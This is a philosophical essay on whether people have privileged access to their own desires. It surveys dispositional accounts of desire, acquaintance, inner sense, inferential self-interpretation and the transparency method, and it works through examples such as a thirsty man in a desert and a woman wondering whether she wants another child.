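David Armstrong, Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith have defended this account or something close to it. It implies that Carson's wanting a drink consists in being disposed to do whatever he thinks will get him one, such as walking towards a petrol station if he believes it has a tap.

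The account is attractive because desires help explain why people act. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defends a view derived from David Hume that a person is motivated to do something only if she has a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger version, which includes the claim that the only mental states action requires are a desire and a belief about means. If a state is a desire because it produces action, it is natural to define desires by that effect. It is also natural to call a desire a disposition, since it leads to action only when the person has the right beliefs and no stronger competing desire.

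One need not accept this last step. Pain makes someone pull her hand away only if nothing is holding it down, yet pain is an experience. A desire might likewise be a felt episode that moves a person to act when conditions allow. Peterson suspects that some philosophers also reject this possibility because they think a desire must last longer than a brief event, but he admits that it is hard to find anyone who explicitly defends that idea.

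The action account must also explain desires that seem to lead to no action. Schroeder imagines an ancient Greek mathematician who wants π to be a rational number, although she knows she can do nothing about it. Peterson answers that she would act if she believed that something, such as a sacrifice to the gods on Olympus, would help. This reply may save the account, but it makes her desire harder to know. She can presumably tell that she wants π to be rational without knowing what she would do if she thought the gods could change it.

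The philosopher G. F. Schueler raises the opposite difficulty, action without desire. He goes to a parents' meeting at a school on a cold winter night because he thinks it is his duty, but says that he does not want to go. Peterson replies that Schueler wants to do his duty more than he wants to stay at home. This use of "want" is reasonable but broader than Schueler's, and someone who sincerely says he does not want to go may not recognise his sense of duty as a desire. The more kinds of motivation the action account counts as desires, the less plausible it is that people can always tell what they want.

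The main rival account defines desire by pleasure. In what Peterson calls a crude version, it runs:

*To desire that P is to be disposed to feel pleasure if it seems that P, or displeasure if it seems that not-P, or both.*

Carson would feel intense relief if he seemed to be drinking, and he is miserable because there seems to be nothing to drink. He can notice these feelings and others can't, which might make this account seem more compatible with privileged access. But his present misery is only a manifestation of the desire, which is a disposition that also includes how he would feel in other circumstances.

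Peterson doubts the account for a different reason. He might want to shovel snow off his driveway to keep a promise to his neighbours, without being disposed to take any pleasure in the thought of shoveling or keeping the promise. The example is less damaging than he suggests, because the definition also includes displeasure, and someone who wants to keep a promise will probably feel bad if the driveway stays blocked.

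Other accounts are harder to classify. T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire that consists in a thought that keeps returning to a person and presents something in a favourable light, as the thought of water no doubt does for Carson. Peterson thinks one could reasonably read this as a disposition too, though Scanlon does not claim that all desires are like this. Peterson concludes that strict dispositionalism is the prevailing view of desire but not the only one.

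### What Carson is aware of

Carson's certainty might be about any of several things. He has a sensation of thirst, with a dry mouth and a tight throat. He keeps thinking about water, and he probably feels drawn to it, an experience that Peterson calls attraction. He is also in a standing state that would lead him to a tap if he knew of one. If the action account is correct, only this standing state is his desire.

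The sensation and the thoughts are easy to distinguish from wanting water. A drug can give someone a dry mouth, and she may want the dryness to stop without wanting to drink. A plumber can think about water all day without wanting any. The felt pull is much closer to wanting, but it is still not a disposition to act.

Suppose Carson reaches a petrol station and somebody hands him a cold bottle of water. He trusts it, nothing distracts him, and he has no reason to hold back, but he leaves it unopened. A defender of the action account would have to say that he didn't want water after all, although he felt exactly the same in the desert as in the original story. Thirsty people almost always drink when they can, so Carson's judgment that he wants water is very likely to be true. But on this account, it is reliable because of a general connection between thirst and drinking, which everyone knows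 about and which Carson did not discover by introspection.

Peterson makes a similar point about hunger. Someone who notices a hunger pang and thinks that food sounds good may infer that he has a standing desire for food. Peterson agrees that this inference is more secure than most inferences about what one wants, but he denies that it amounts to privileged access, because the inference itself is not first-personal.

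The desert case therefore gives less support to privileged access to desires than it first seems to. Carson may be certain only that he is thirsty, or that he feels drawn to water, and our confidence in his reports of these feelings may carry over to his report of what he wants. A strict dispositionalist could accept that Carson has privileged access to all his sensations and still ask how he knows what he desires.

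The difficulty is clearer when there is no sensation to confuse with the desire. A woman who wants her friends to be healthy might be busy with her tax return, neither thinking about them nor feeling anything about them. Few people would say she has stopped wanting them to be well. If we asked her whether she wanted this, she would say yes as readily as Carson says he wants water. Peterson mentions both desires among those that people obviously know they have.

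When we ask her, she may feel a moment's concern, or she may remember having worried about a friend last month. Either would be evidence of her lasting desire, but not the desire itself. If a quick and confident answer is enough to show privileged access, she has it as much as Carson does. In that case, discovering that some desires are felt episodes would not help, because hers is not one. If such an answer is not enough, we need another reason to think that Carson has privileged access to his desire.

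### Boghossian's puzzle about water

Peterson considers Boghossian's puzzle about relational mental states the most similar to his own. Boghossian's puzzle concerns the content of mental states, or what they are about. Externalists hold that content depends partly on a person's surroundings.

A thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's, adapted to Carson, shows why this might be a problem. Carson has a twin on a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition. The twin is in the same sort of desert with the same sort of thirst, and both say "I want water". An externalist will say that they want different liquids, because each uses the word for the liquid found where he lives. But neither could tell by introspection which liquid that is.

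Boghossian argued that people cannot have privileged access to relational properties like this one, and therefore that externalism is incompatible with privileged access to content. The argument has the same form as Peterson's. Each starts with a popular theory that a mental state depends, by its nature, on something introspection doesn't seem to reveal.

However, Boghossian's puzzle threatens Carson's knowledge that *water* is what he wants, while Peterson's threatens his knowledge that he *wants* it. Rejecting externalism doesn't solve Peterson's puzzle, because even if the content of a desire were entirely in Carson's head, the desire could still be a disposition to act. Treating the desire as a felt pull doesn't solve Boghossian's puzzle either, since the twins feel the same pull.

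To explain how people know their own thoughts, Burge proposed that a judgment about one's own thought takes over the content of that thought. When Carson judges "I am thinking about water", he is thinking about water in making that judgment, so he can't be wrong about which liquid he has in mind, and neither can his twin. But judging that he wants water is not a way of wanting it. Burge's proposal may explain how Carson knows what his desire is about, but not how he knows that it is a desire.

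### Giving up a claim

Peterson gives up strict dispositionalism because he thinks some desires, including those of very thirsty people, are felt episodes of attraction, not dispositions. He accepts that there are also standing desires, but denies that anyone has privileged access to them. If he is right, Carson can have privileged access to what he wants, while the woman doing her taxes can have such access only to a new desire she feels when she thinks of her friends. Peterson also recognises that giving up strict dispositionalism doesn't by itself show that people have privileged access to any desire, since a person could have a felt desire without knowing it.

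Pearce (2016), in *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire*, raises a related problem. On the traditional view, a state is a desire rather than a belief because of its functional role, roughly what causes it and what it causes. Pearce argues that this makes it hard to explain how people have privileged access even to their conscious, occurrent desires. So it may not be enough to show that Carson's desire is occurrent. If it counts as a desire only because of what it would make him do, he still has to know something about its effects to know that it is a desire. Pearce proposes instead that desires differ from beliefs in what they represent, because a desire represents something as rewarding.

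Other philosophers would give up the claim that people have privileged access to some of their desires. Peter Carruthers, whom Peterson lists among the sceptics, holds that people have direct access only to states with a sensory character, such as perceptions, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech. They learn about their judgments, decisions and desires by interpreting this material, along with their behaviour and circumstances, with the same ability they use to interpret other people. This interpretation is quick and unconscious, so its results seem immediate. Carruthers can therefore agree that Carson is directly aware of his thirst and almost certainly right that he wants water, but deny that Carson knows of this desire by a special method.

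Quassim Cassam makes a more limited claim, about standing attitudes only, in *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, a draft chapter of his 2014 book on self-knowledge. He argues that inference is a key source of people's knowledge of these attitudes, and that the evidence may include their behaviour, dreams, inner speech and passing feelings. He allows that they may know their feelings, and even their occurrent judgments, without inference.

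One of Cassam's examples, the desire for a cool drink, is close to Carson's. Critics say that people know simple desires like this one without inference. Cassam replies that the inference may be too fast to notice, and that someone who tells a waiter he would like a cool drink is ordering one rather than describing his mind. The second reply doesn't apply to Carson, who is alone in the desert. So Cassam would have to say that Carson quickly infers his desire from his thirst and his thoughts about water. Nobody else feels Carson's thirst, but he could describe it to a friend, who could then draw the same conclusion.

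To support the idea that people infer their attitudes, Cassam cites a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Sixty students did long, repetitive tasks. The experimenters paid some of them $1, and others $20, to tell a waiting student that the tasks were enjoyable, while a control group only did the tasks. Those who got $1 later rated the tasks as significantly more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. The psychologist Daryl Bem suggested that the students had judged their own attitudes as an observer would. An observer would infer that someone who praised the tasks for $1 had probably enjoyed them, but would attribute the praise of someone paid $20 to the money.

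Cassam does not claim that this proves his view, and he notes that Bem's theory is controversial among psychologists. The theory also gives us little reason to think that Carson infers his desire, because Bem held that people rely on such outward evidence to the extent that their internal cues are weak or ambiguous, and Carson's thirst is strong and unambiguous.

Cassam also argues that people must know their attitudes by inference, because they do not know them by inner observation or on the basis of nothing. Even if he is right about standing attitudes, this does not settle how people know desires that are passing feelings, if there are any. Cassam is therefore closer to Peterson than he first appears. Both deny that people have privileged access to their standing desires, and Cassam uses the word "desire" only for these. Carruthers opposes Peterson more directly, since he thinks that people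 have to interpret even their occurrent desires.

Smith would instead reject the claim that people never have privileged access to dispositional states. He can then say that Carson's desire is a disposition to act and that Carson has privileged access to it. This preserves both the most popular account of desire and the natural description of the case, and it might extend to the woman who wants her friends to be healthy. Peterson reports which claim Smith would reject but does not say how Smith thinks Carson knows about his disposition. A defender of this solution has to describe a method that only Carson can use and that lets him know, with near certainty, that he is in a state defined by what he would do.

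## Whether looking inward can reveal a disposition

Smith's solution requires a method that only Carson could use to discover, with near certainty, a state that consists in what he would do. The traditional candidate is introspection, in which Carson turns his attention from the road and the empty bottle to his own mind. Some philosophers think of this as direct contact with a mental state, and others as a kind of perception. A more modest proposal is that people infer what they want from the passing thoughts and feelings they notice.

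### Acquaintance and the test of doubt

Bertrand Russell used the word "acquaintance" for direct awareness of something, with no intermediary. On his view, as Peterson summarises it, a man who looks at a table knows about the table only through his visual experience, but he is directly aware of the experience itself. Russell took this relation to be non-causal and impossible to analyse into anything simpler. It lets the man know his own experience without inferring it, whereas he has to infer his wife's experience from what she says and does.

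Russell borrowed Descartes's method of doubt to decide what people are acquainted with. If someone can rationally doubt that a thing exists, he is not acquainted with it. Someone who seems to see a table can rationally doubt that there is a table in front of him, since he might be hallucinating, but he can hardly doubt that he is having the experience.

Carson cannot seriously doubt that his throat feels dry, but he can doubt that he would drink if somebody handed him water, even assuming nothing would interfere. Peterson concludes that at most the manifestations of a disposition, such as the thoughts and feelings it produces, pass the test. He thinks people probably can't be acquainted with a disposition, though he does not say that such acquaintance is logically impossible.

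A strict dispositionalist might object that Carson cannot doubt that he *wants water*. If wanting water is the disposition, then he cannot doubt the disposition when he thinks of it as wanting water. This objection to the test is correct, because what a person can doubt depends on how he thinks of the thing, as Lois Lane's beliefs about Superman and Clark Kent show. Carson's doubt that he would drink therefore does not prove that he isn't acquainted with the state.

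Recent accounts of acquaintance give a better reason to deny that Carson is acquainted with his disposition. Gertler and David Chalmers hold that a person's judgment about her own state can have that state as one of its parts. When she attends to a pain and judges that she feels *this*, the pain is part of her judgment, so she can't make that judgment without it. What Carson would do at a tap he hasn't reached can't be part of a judgment he makes now. According to Peterson's journal article, most acquaintance theorists also limit acquaintance to things that are just as they seem. If it hurts, there is pain, but it may seem to a man that he is disposed to share his last bottle when he isn't. Even Laurence BonJour, who thinks people are acquainted with some of their attitudes, includes only conscious, occurrent ones.

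Acquaintance may therefore satisfy both conditions of privileged access for Carson's sensations. But if his desire is a disposition to act, none of these accounts applies to it.

### A scanner that might misfire

David Armstrong and William Lycan instead compare introspection to perception. In their theory, usually called the inner sense theory, an attention mechanism in the brain scans a mental state such as a pain. The scan makes the person aware of the pain, and this awareness causes her to believe that she is in pain. Roche's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *Self-Knowledge: A Defense of an Extrospective Account*, follows Sydney Shoemaker, a critic of the theory, in identifying two of its essential features. The mental state causes the belief through a mechanism that normally produces true beliefs, and the state exists whether or not anyone perceives it.

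The second feature separates inner sense from acquaintance. On the inner sense theory, a pain and the belief about it are as distinct as a tree and the belief that there is a tree, so either could occur without the other. Lycan accepts that a scanner could misfire and lead someone to report a severe pain when she has none. This rules out absolute certainty, but the theory can still meet the security condition in its externalist form if the scanner hardly ever misfires.

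Peterson doubts that reliability is the right measure. He imagines a neuroscientist who alters Sophie's scanner while she sleeps, so that it regularly registers pains that do not exist. The neuroscientist also makes her behave as if she felt them. Peterson thinks Sophie's beliefs about these pains are false but well justified, and concludes that a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable process.

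Lycan's defender can answer that Sophie's introspection is still reliable in general, since she can tell as well as ever what she sees or thinks. But this answer requires a principled way of deciding which process produced her belief, because introspection is mostly reliable while introspection of pain after Alvin's operation is not. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory that measures security by the reliability of a process. Choosing the description that makes the process most reliable doesn't solve it. "Introspection by Carson at noon on the day his car broke down" might describe a process he used only once, which would count as perfectly reliable if he happened to be right.

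Michaelian is more hopeful. He argues that introspection, defined narrowly, is probably reliable, despite psychological findings about people's introspective mistakes that seem to show otherwise. He argues that the leading theories of how people attribute mental states give a reason to define it this way.

Michaelian defends access only to the contents of occurrent attitudes. He reports Gertler's suggestion, in a 2002 paper, that the attitude itself, such as its being a desire rather than a belief, may be dispositional. Even if Michaelian is right, Carson might reliably learn through introspection that he has some attitude about drinking water without learning that it is a desire.

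### Connecting one brain to another

Armstrong accepted that a scanner is exclusive to its owner only because of how human brains happen to be connected. Lycan likewise allowed for access to another mind by "some futuristically special rewiring". Suppose a surgeon connects a woman's scanner to Carson's brain. It detects his thirst, and she comes to believe, without inference, that he is thirsty. She has then learned this fact by the same method Carson uses. If "in principle" covers every conceivable arrangement, scanning is not uniquely first-personal. Gertler used such cases against the inner sense theory in 2000. According to Peterson, however, her 2011 book allows that the theory might account for exclusive access in a weakened sense.

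Peterson rejects the inner sense theory but defends it on this point. He proposes that "in principle" should mean "in nearby possible worlds", situations that could easily have come about. Nobody scans Carson's brain in any of those. If people regularly scanned each other's brains, they would no longer have privileged access by this method, and Peterson thinks inner sense theorists would happily accept this.

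It is still odd that a woman's privileged access to her own toothache could end because a clinic across town started connecting its patients' brains, even though nothing about her or her scanner had changed. The proposal also counts too many methods as privileged. Carson is alone, and could easily have stayed alone for hours. If he infers that he wants water from the way he keeps shaking the empty bottle, nobody else uses that method to learn about him, in the actual world or in many nearby ones. But watching what someone does with a bottle is a standard example of a method that other people can use.

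A better test would be whether other people present could use the same kind of method, using actual human faculties. A companion could watch Carson shake the bottle but could not scan his brain. Inner sense therefore meets the condition on method under this test, at least while human brains are not connected to one another.

### Telling a desire from a belief

A scanner that is both reliable and exclusive must still detect dispositions. Alvin Goldman, who is sympathetic to the inner sense theory, found it hard to see how a dispositional property "could be directly causally registered" in introspection. Peterson agrees and compares the case with vision. We may see a vase shatter and infer that it was fragile, but we do not see its fragility. If a person learns of her desires in the same way, and desires are dispositions to act, her best evidence is what she does, which other people can observe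 too.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (2003) proposed a monitoring mechanism that gives people beliefs about their own attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. In their model, the mind has a Belief Box and a Desire Box, which hold representations of what the person believes and wants. Suppose the Belief Box contains the representation *there is beer in the fridge*. The mechanism copies it, puts "I believe that" in front of the copy, and places the result in the Belief Box, so the person now believes that she believes there is beer in the fridge. For a desire, it copies a representation from the Desire Box, adds "I desire that", and places the result in the Belief Box. Nichols and Stich thought such a mechanism would be trivial to build.

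Copying explains how the report gets the content right, but not how the monitor selects the words in front of it, such as "I believe" or "I want". A person can believe, want or fear the same thing, so the content doesn't settle which words are correct. The boxes don't settle it either, because Nichols and Stich do not claim that they are places in the brain. A representation is in the Desire Box only in the sense that it has the causal role of a desire, such as combining with beliefs to produce action. Goldman therefore asked how a monitor could detect what role a given representation plays.

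Goldman thought that a separate monitor for each kind of attitude would remove the difficulty, but he rejected the idea as extravagant. Peterson and Roche both reply that it would not. A monitor for desires would work only if it received nothing but desires. Roche thinks it implausible that the brain stores all desires in one area, so the monitor would have to respond to something that distinguishes them from other states.

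Roche explains what this could be with the example of a married man. Being married is a relation to someone else, so nobody can see it just by examining the man, but people can see his wedding ring. In the same way, a monitor could recognise desires if nearly all of them, and hardly any other states, shared some detectable property.

Roche doubts that this property is a feeling, because there does not seem to be a distinct feeling for each kind of attitude, and unconscious attitudes presumably have none. He prefers neural properties because they help to determine what a state causes. The brain may realise desires in many ways, just as a corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew with two arms both pull corks. But a short list of alternative marks would serve the monitor as well as a single one. When he wrote, Roche knew of no data on how the brain realises attitudes.

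Such a mark would let inner sense reveal a disposition indirectly, although Goldman thought inner sense could not reveal dispositions. Carson's brain would detect the mark, and he would come to believe that he wanted water without thinking about what he would do.

But a man who wears a wedding ring without being married will still look married. Similarly, if a state carried the neural mark of a desire but would never lead Carson to drink, he would still report wanting water. How secure his report is depends on how closely the mark correlates with the disposition. He can't check this by introspection, which gives him only the report. An externalist will accept that if the correlation is almost perfect. Roche requires only that it hold for most desires, which may be enough for ordinary knowledge but not for privileged access.

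Peterson also objects that the copying mechanism would make self-knowledge too easy. Someone may be unable to tell whether she believes that the next president will have liberal sympathies or merely hopes so, but if a monitor automatically added the right words, she would know. This objection is weaker, because her attitude may be unsettled, in which case even a perfect monitor would have nothing definite to detect.

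### Katherine and the second child

In *Knowing What One Wants* (2009), the philosopher Krista Lawlor begins with people who are trying to find out what they want. One example is Katherine, a young woman who is watching her son sleep in his crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She can't tell whether this is a question, an answer or an instruction. She starts to pay attention to what she thinks and feels. While putting away clothes that her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance announces her own pregnancy, Katherine feels something that could be envy.

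A mother tries saying "I want another child" to see whether it seems right. She may feel at ease, or she may think that this isn't quite it. If she deliberately reviews her daydreams, she may notice that the child in them is always just like her son. Perhaps she really wants to relive his early years.

Lawlor calls this method causal self-interpretation. Katherine asks what keeps bringing these thoughts back, and infers the desire that would best explain them. She does not ask what it would be reasonable for someone in her position to want. Lawlor speculates that desires produce absorbing images because a desire that holds a person's attention is more likely to lead to action. If so, the images are real effects of the desire, although nobody designed them to reveal it.

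Two signs suggest that Katherine has found the right answer. The desire for a child explains her daydreams, and the daydreams change once she ascribes that desire to herself. She now feels hope or anticipation, and wonders how to have a child rather than whether she wants one. Lawlor does not treat these signs as proof. Some people will accept any answer that ends their uncertainty, and trying out an answer for a while is a way of testing it. Lawlor makes a good case that Katherine can learn what she wants by inference, but doesn't claim the near certainty that privileged access requires.

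Cassam uses Katherine's case in *Self-Knowledge and Inference* to support his view that people infer their standing attitudes. Such inferences rely on assumptions about how minds work that a person may never have put into words. Katherine, for instance, must assume that lingering over memories of a newborn is a sign of wanting a baby. A person's reaction to their own words can also be evidence. Cassam imagines a customer who orders champagne and realises, as soon as he has spoken, that he would rather have a vodka martini.

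Boghossian objected that people could never begin to acquire self-knowledge if they had to infer all of it from other beliefs they knew they had. Cassam replies that Katherine begins with passing thoughts and feelings, which she may know without inference. So her method may start from something to which she has privileged access, even though the desire she infers is a standing one.

### Whether her partner could do the same

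Peterson argues that if Katherine told her partner everything she has noticed, her partner could draw the same inference and know the result as securely as she does, so the method is not uniquely first-personal. Cassam says much the same about Katherine's friend Melissa but does not see this as a problem. He thinks Katherine and Melissa have different evidence but the same way of knowing, and he doubts that self-knowledge differs in kind from knowledge of other people.

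The best reply on Katherine's behalf is that only she gets the evidence first-hand. Her partner has to take her word for the longing and the envy, and then draw an inference from what she says. That she can tell him about them does not show that he can use her method. If Carson told a friend about his dry throat, the friend would know about it too, but Carson's way of knowing would still be exclusive to him.

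Peterson answers that Katherine uses two methods. She first attends to her feelings, which only she can do, and then infers a desire from them, which anyone could do. He argues that if one piece of first-personal evidence made the whole inference first-personal, one piece would also make a long deliberation first-personal, even if the rest of the evidence were public. On that view, a woman who used an X-ray, two doctors' letters and a twinge in her knee to conclude that she had arthritis would have learned it by a uniquely first-personal method.

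The comparison with the arthritic knee is not quite fair to Katherine, since all her evidence may be first-personal. Her defender could exclude the knee case by requiring that every important piece of evidence be first-personal. But Peterson is right that she cannot learn what her feelings are signs of just by having them. She also relies on a general belief about where such feelings come from, and her partner may have better grounds for applying that belief to her, because he remembers other plans that she longed for and then dropped. Her method is exclusive to her only because of its first stage, in which she notices her feelings, and the privacy of Otto's stored beliefs is derivative in the same way.

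### How much the promptings can prove

Whether Katherine's method counts as exclusive would matter less if the method were not secure enough. Her envy may have another source. Peterson suggests that she might want the experience of telling people that she is pregnant, and adds that people often rely on very few promptings.

More promptings should help. Suppose Katherine starts with even odds that she wants another child, and each prompting has a probability of 0.8 if she has the desire and 0.3 if she doesn't. If the promptings are independent, Bayes' theorem implies that each one multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or 8/3. The first raises the odds to 8 to 3, which is a probability of 8/11, or about 0.73. A second raises the probability to about 0.88, a third to about 0.95, and a fifth to more than 0.99.

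The promptings are independent if, once we know whether Katherine has the desire, one prompting makes another neither more nor less likely. This is doubtful in her case. Sorting her son's old clothes may have made her wistful about how fast he is growing, and this mood could produce the memory, the envy and the words in her head whether or not she wanted another child. If the mood always produces all three or none, the second and third promptings add no evidence to the first, and the probability that she wants another child stays at 0.73.

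In a middle case, it is equally likely that one mood governs all the promptings and that they arise independently. The probability of getting all three is then (0.8 + 0.8³)/2, or 0.656, if she has the desire, and (0.3 + 0.3³)/2, or about 0.164, if she doesn't. Her confidence that she has the desire should then be about 0.80.

| Promptings noticed | All independent | Even chance of a shared mood | One mood behind all |
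|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Two | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Three | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

In the middle case, further promptings of the same sort eventually lower her confidence. After ten it would be about 0.75, because ten in a row suggest that a single mood lies behind them all.

Repetition also won't rule out a rival desire that explains the promptings equally well. If wanting her son's early years again would also give each prompting a probability of 0.8, further promptings won't change the odds between the two desires. Katherine needs a different kind of evidence, such as how she feels when she imagines a daughter who is nothing like her son. Lawlor's method allows this, since Katherine can choose what to imagine as well as wait for images to come.

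Simple bodily wants are much easier to infer. Suppose a man has a 0.95 probability of feeling Carson's kind of thirst if he wants water, and only a 0.01 probability if he doesn't. If he starts from even odds, feeling this thirst raises the probability that he wants water to about 0.99. An inference from an inner prompting can thus come close to certainty if almost nothing else produces that prompting. But the two probabilities are facts about people in general, and a friend who believed Carson's description of his thirst could make the same calculation.

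Peterson considers the reply that people make no inference at all. On this view, the brain may be built so that certain feelings make a person believe she has the corresponding desire. Carson's thirst would then cause him to believe he wants water, and since nobody else can feel his thirst, nobody else could form the belief in that way. Peterson answers that we would need empirical reasons to accept this, and that such feelings often occur without the disposition. The second point is persuasive for envy, but much less so for extreme thirst.

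If people are built like this, an externalist could say that Carson has privileged access to his desire for water even if that desire is a disposition to act. An internalist would still want to know what reason Carson has for believing that he has the desire. Peterson notes that many philosophers reject inner sense on similar grounds, because a belief that merely appears in someone's mind, however reliably, seems to leave her like a clairvoyant.

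## Whether thinking about the world can reveal a disposition

In 1982 Gareth Evans suggested that people often find out what they believe without examining their own minds. He wrote that if someone asked him whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would have to attend to the same outward facts as if he were asked whether there would be one. He would think about armies and alliances, and once he had reached a view, he could say what he believed. Philosophers call this the transparency method because a person looks through her belief at what it is about.

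A strict dispositionalist has good reason to hope that the method works. If Carson could discover that he wants water by thinking about water, he would need only the abilities he already uses to think about roads and petrol stations. He would not need an inner scanner that can recognise a disposition, or have to work out how he would act in situations he has never been in. But reaching a conclusion about water is different from being ready to go and get some, so a defender of the method has to explain why the conclusion should reliably indicate the readiness.

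### Byrne's rule for belief

Byrne states the method as a rule for forming beliefs. An ordinary rule of this kind is that if the clouds are dark grey, one should believe that it will rain soon. His rule for finding out what one believes, which he calls BEL, is:

*If p, believe that you believe that p.*

The letter p stands for any statement. Such a rule would be useless for learning what Pam believes, and it is not obvious why Jim should be able to learn any more about his own mind from facts about the weather.

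Byrne answers by distinguishing between following a rule and trying to follow it. A person follows a rule only if she draws the conclusion because she knows that the condition holds. She tries to follow it if she draws the conclusion because she believes that the condition holds, whether or not it does. Someone who mistakes smoke for dark clouds tries to follow the rule about the weather, and she may well be wrong about the rain. But if Jim tries to follow BEL and wrongly thinks that it is raining, his conclusion that he believes it is raining is still true, because he could not have reasoned from the premise without believing it. He could in theory lose the belief just before he reaches the conclusion, but Byrne considers this too unlikely to matter.

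BEL therefore seems to meet both requirements for privileged access, since it is very reliable and works only for the person who uses it. Byrne admits that a belief can be true, and even hard to get wrong, without amounting to knowledge, but he thinks critics now have to show what beliefs formed by following BEL lack.

Fred Dretske would object that BEL gives Jim no reason to think he believes it is raining. The rain is not evidence that he believes this, since it often rains without his noticing. In his dissertation, Michael Roche accepts this point but replies that a reliable method can give knowledge without giving reasons. BEL may then satisfy an externalist, but an internalist can object, as with inner sense, that it leaves Jim like a clairvoyant who has reliable beliefs but no reasons for them.

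Roche's *Knowing What One Believes* raises a doubt that matters more if beliefs are dispositions. BEL is infallible only if anyone who judges that something is so thereby comes to believe it. Christopher Peacocke described a university administrator who judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country. Her hiring decisions make it clear that she does not really believe this. If she uses BEL, she will ascribe to herself a belief she lacks.

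Aaron Zimmerman replied that the administrator does believe foreign degrees are just as good while she is making the judgment, and stops believing it when her attention moves elsewhere. This keeps BEL free of error, but it makes the belief last only as long as the thought. Knowing that she believed this for a moment in the morning would not help the administrator when she opens the next application.

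### Finding a belief or making one

Gertler accepts that a person who uses BEL will end up with a true belief about what she believes, but objects that it may not answer the question she began with. Suppose someone asks the woman reading with her back to the window whether she believes it is raining. If she uses BEL, she will turn round, see the rain and say that she does. Her answer is true when she gives it, but she formed the belief only after hearing the question.

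Gertler compares BEL with her rule for learning whether one's toes are wiggling. A person can't use that rule to find out whether her toes were already wiggling when somebody asked, because following it makes her wiggle them. In the same way, a person who uses BEL answers a question about what she believes by making up her mind, so she can't learn from it whether she already had the belief.

An account of privileged access should therefore explain more than reliability and exclusiveness, and Gertler adds two conditions. First, if a person does not believe something when she starts to wonder whether she believes it, she will not end up ascribing that belief to herself. Second, if she does believe it at that point, she will normally end up ascribing it to herself, perhaps after some investigation.

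She could guard against false positives by refusing to consult any new evidence. People would have to do this to discover that they believe there are no bicycles on the moon. Gertler compares them to a diner who faces a mirror and is asked whether he can see in it who is at the table behind him. Although the person is behind him, he has to keep looking ahead, because if he turned round and recognised her, he could no longer honestly answer the question about the mirror. Similarly, someone may be thinking about bicycles and the moon while searching only her own stock of information. Gertler argues that such a search is a way of looking inward.

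If Gertler is right, Byrne can't just add the restriction to his rule. BEL is supposed to start from a fact about the world, so that a person can use it without already knowing anything about her own mind. But to keep new evidence out, she has to tell it apart from information she already had. Even a perfectly rational thinker would need the restriction to avoid reporting a belief she had only just formed. Gertler remarks that an omniscient being could find out what he believed by looking outward, because he already has a belief about everything.

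Roche replies that people can meet the restriction without trying to. Someone who wonders at her desk whether she believes there will be a third world war usually has no new evidence in front of her, so she relies on information she already had. When two people are looking at a darkening sky and one asks, "Do you think there's going to be a storm?", he probably wants to know about the weather, not the other person's beliefs. And if someone wonders about her own belief when good evidence is in plain view, Roche expects her to lose interest in what she believes and turn to the evidence, because people generally want their beliefs to be true.

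Thinking about the world can also fail to reveal a person's existing belief if he draws a new conclusion from information he already had. Roche imagines Gareth, who believes that Hillary Clinton will be the next president. Gareth also believes three other things that together imply it will be Joe Biden, but he has never connected them. If he now considers who will be the next president, he may notice the implication and judge that it will be Biden, in which case he will not discover the belief he had a moment ago. Roche suspects that this seldom happens, because people usually notice the relevance of such information when they first acquire it.

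He concludes that people who lack a belief will *most often* not ascribe it to themselves. He acknowledges that this is weaker than Gertler's first condition, but doubts that an account of self-knowledge has to meet the stronger one. His reply is persuasive for idle questions about world wars, but less so when it matters what someone already thinks. A judge might ask a prospective juror, who has a newspaper report of the crime open in front of her, whether she already believes that the defendant is guilty. It would not help for her to lose interest in that question and start weighing the report.

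Roche's argument that a person's judgment will usually match her earlier belief is also limited to beliefs that she can readily recall or would agree to as soon as the question came up. Considering the question produces the matching judgment in these cases, as we would expect and as with Smithies's account of belief, but Roche still has to show that she would also act on that judgment. He regards people like Peacocke's administrator as exceptions, so his case depends on how rare such people are.

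### Nick and the spilt salt

Gertler's main example is Nick, whose family taught him that spilling salt brings bad luck unless one drops a pinch over one's shoulder. As an adult he knows this is superstition, since people often spill salt and come to no harm. But whenever he spills some, he feels a sense of doom and cannot stop himself from dropping a few grains over his shoulder. When he is in a self-destructive mood, he spills salt on purpose and skips the ritual, as someone else might drive too fast.

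Suppose Nick is asked whether he believes that spilling salt brings bad luck. If he uses the transparency method, he will recall the evidence about salt and luck and firmly answer no. Gertler thinks a person has this belief if, other things being equal, he avoids spilling salt when he wants to avoid bad luck, spills it when he wants to attract bad luck, and is afraid when he wants to avoid bad luck and thinks he has spilt some. Nick meets all these conditions, so on her view he has the belief and has failed to detect it. He might do better to imagine the salt falling and notice his dread, but then he would be attending to his own reaction and not to whether spilling salt brings bad luck.

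A defender of transparency can deny that the superstition is a belief, because Nick's knowledge of the evidence doesn't affect it. Tamar Gendler proposed the word "alief" for attitudes that make people feel and act as if something were so when they judge that it isn't. Gertler replies that her conditions are enough for belief, and that people often keep a belief after discovering that the evidence is against it, which psychologists call belief perseverance. For example, some philosophers conclude that nobody has free will but can't stop believing that they choose what to eat. Eric Funkhouser describes a young American who believes that only Christianity leads to paradise, and still believes it after realising that he would have thought the same of Islam if he had grown up in Iran.

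Gertler cites research on implicit bias to show that such cases are common. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. Mahzarin Banaji and other psychologists have used it to argue that nearly everybody has biases they would not report. Banaji said she was "taken aback" by her own, which included a bias against seeing women as career-oriented. Gertler calls these biases a kind of belief because they affect what people intend and do.

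This evidence is weaker than the example of Nick. A person who is slightly slower to pair women's names with career words may associate women with home life, but an association is not yet a belief that women care less about their careers. On Gertler's conditions, Nick's superstition counts as a belief because it combines with different desires to produce different actions. A difference in sorting speed does not show that an association does this. So research on implicit bias may reveal a large gap between what people say and how they react without showing how often they have full beliefs they would deny.

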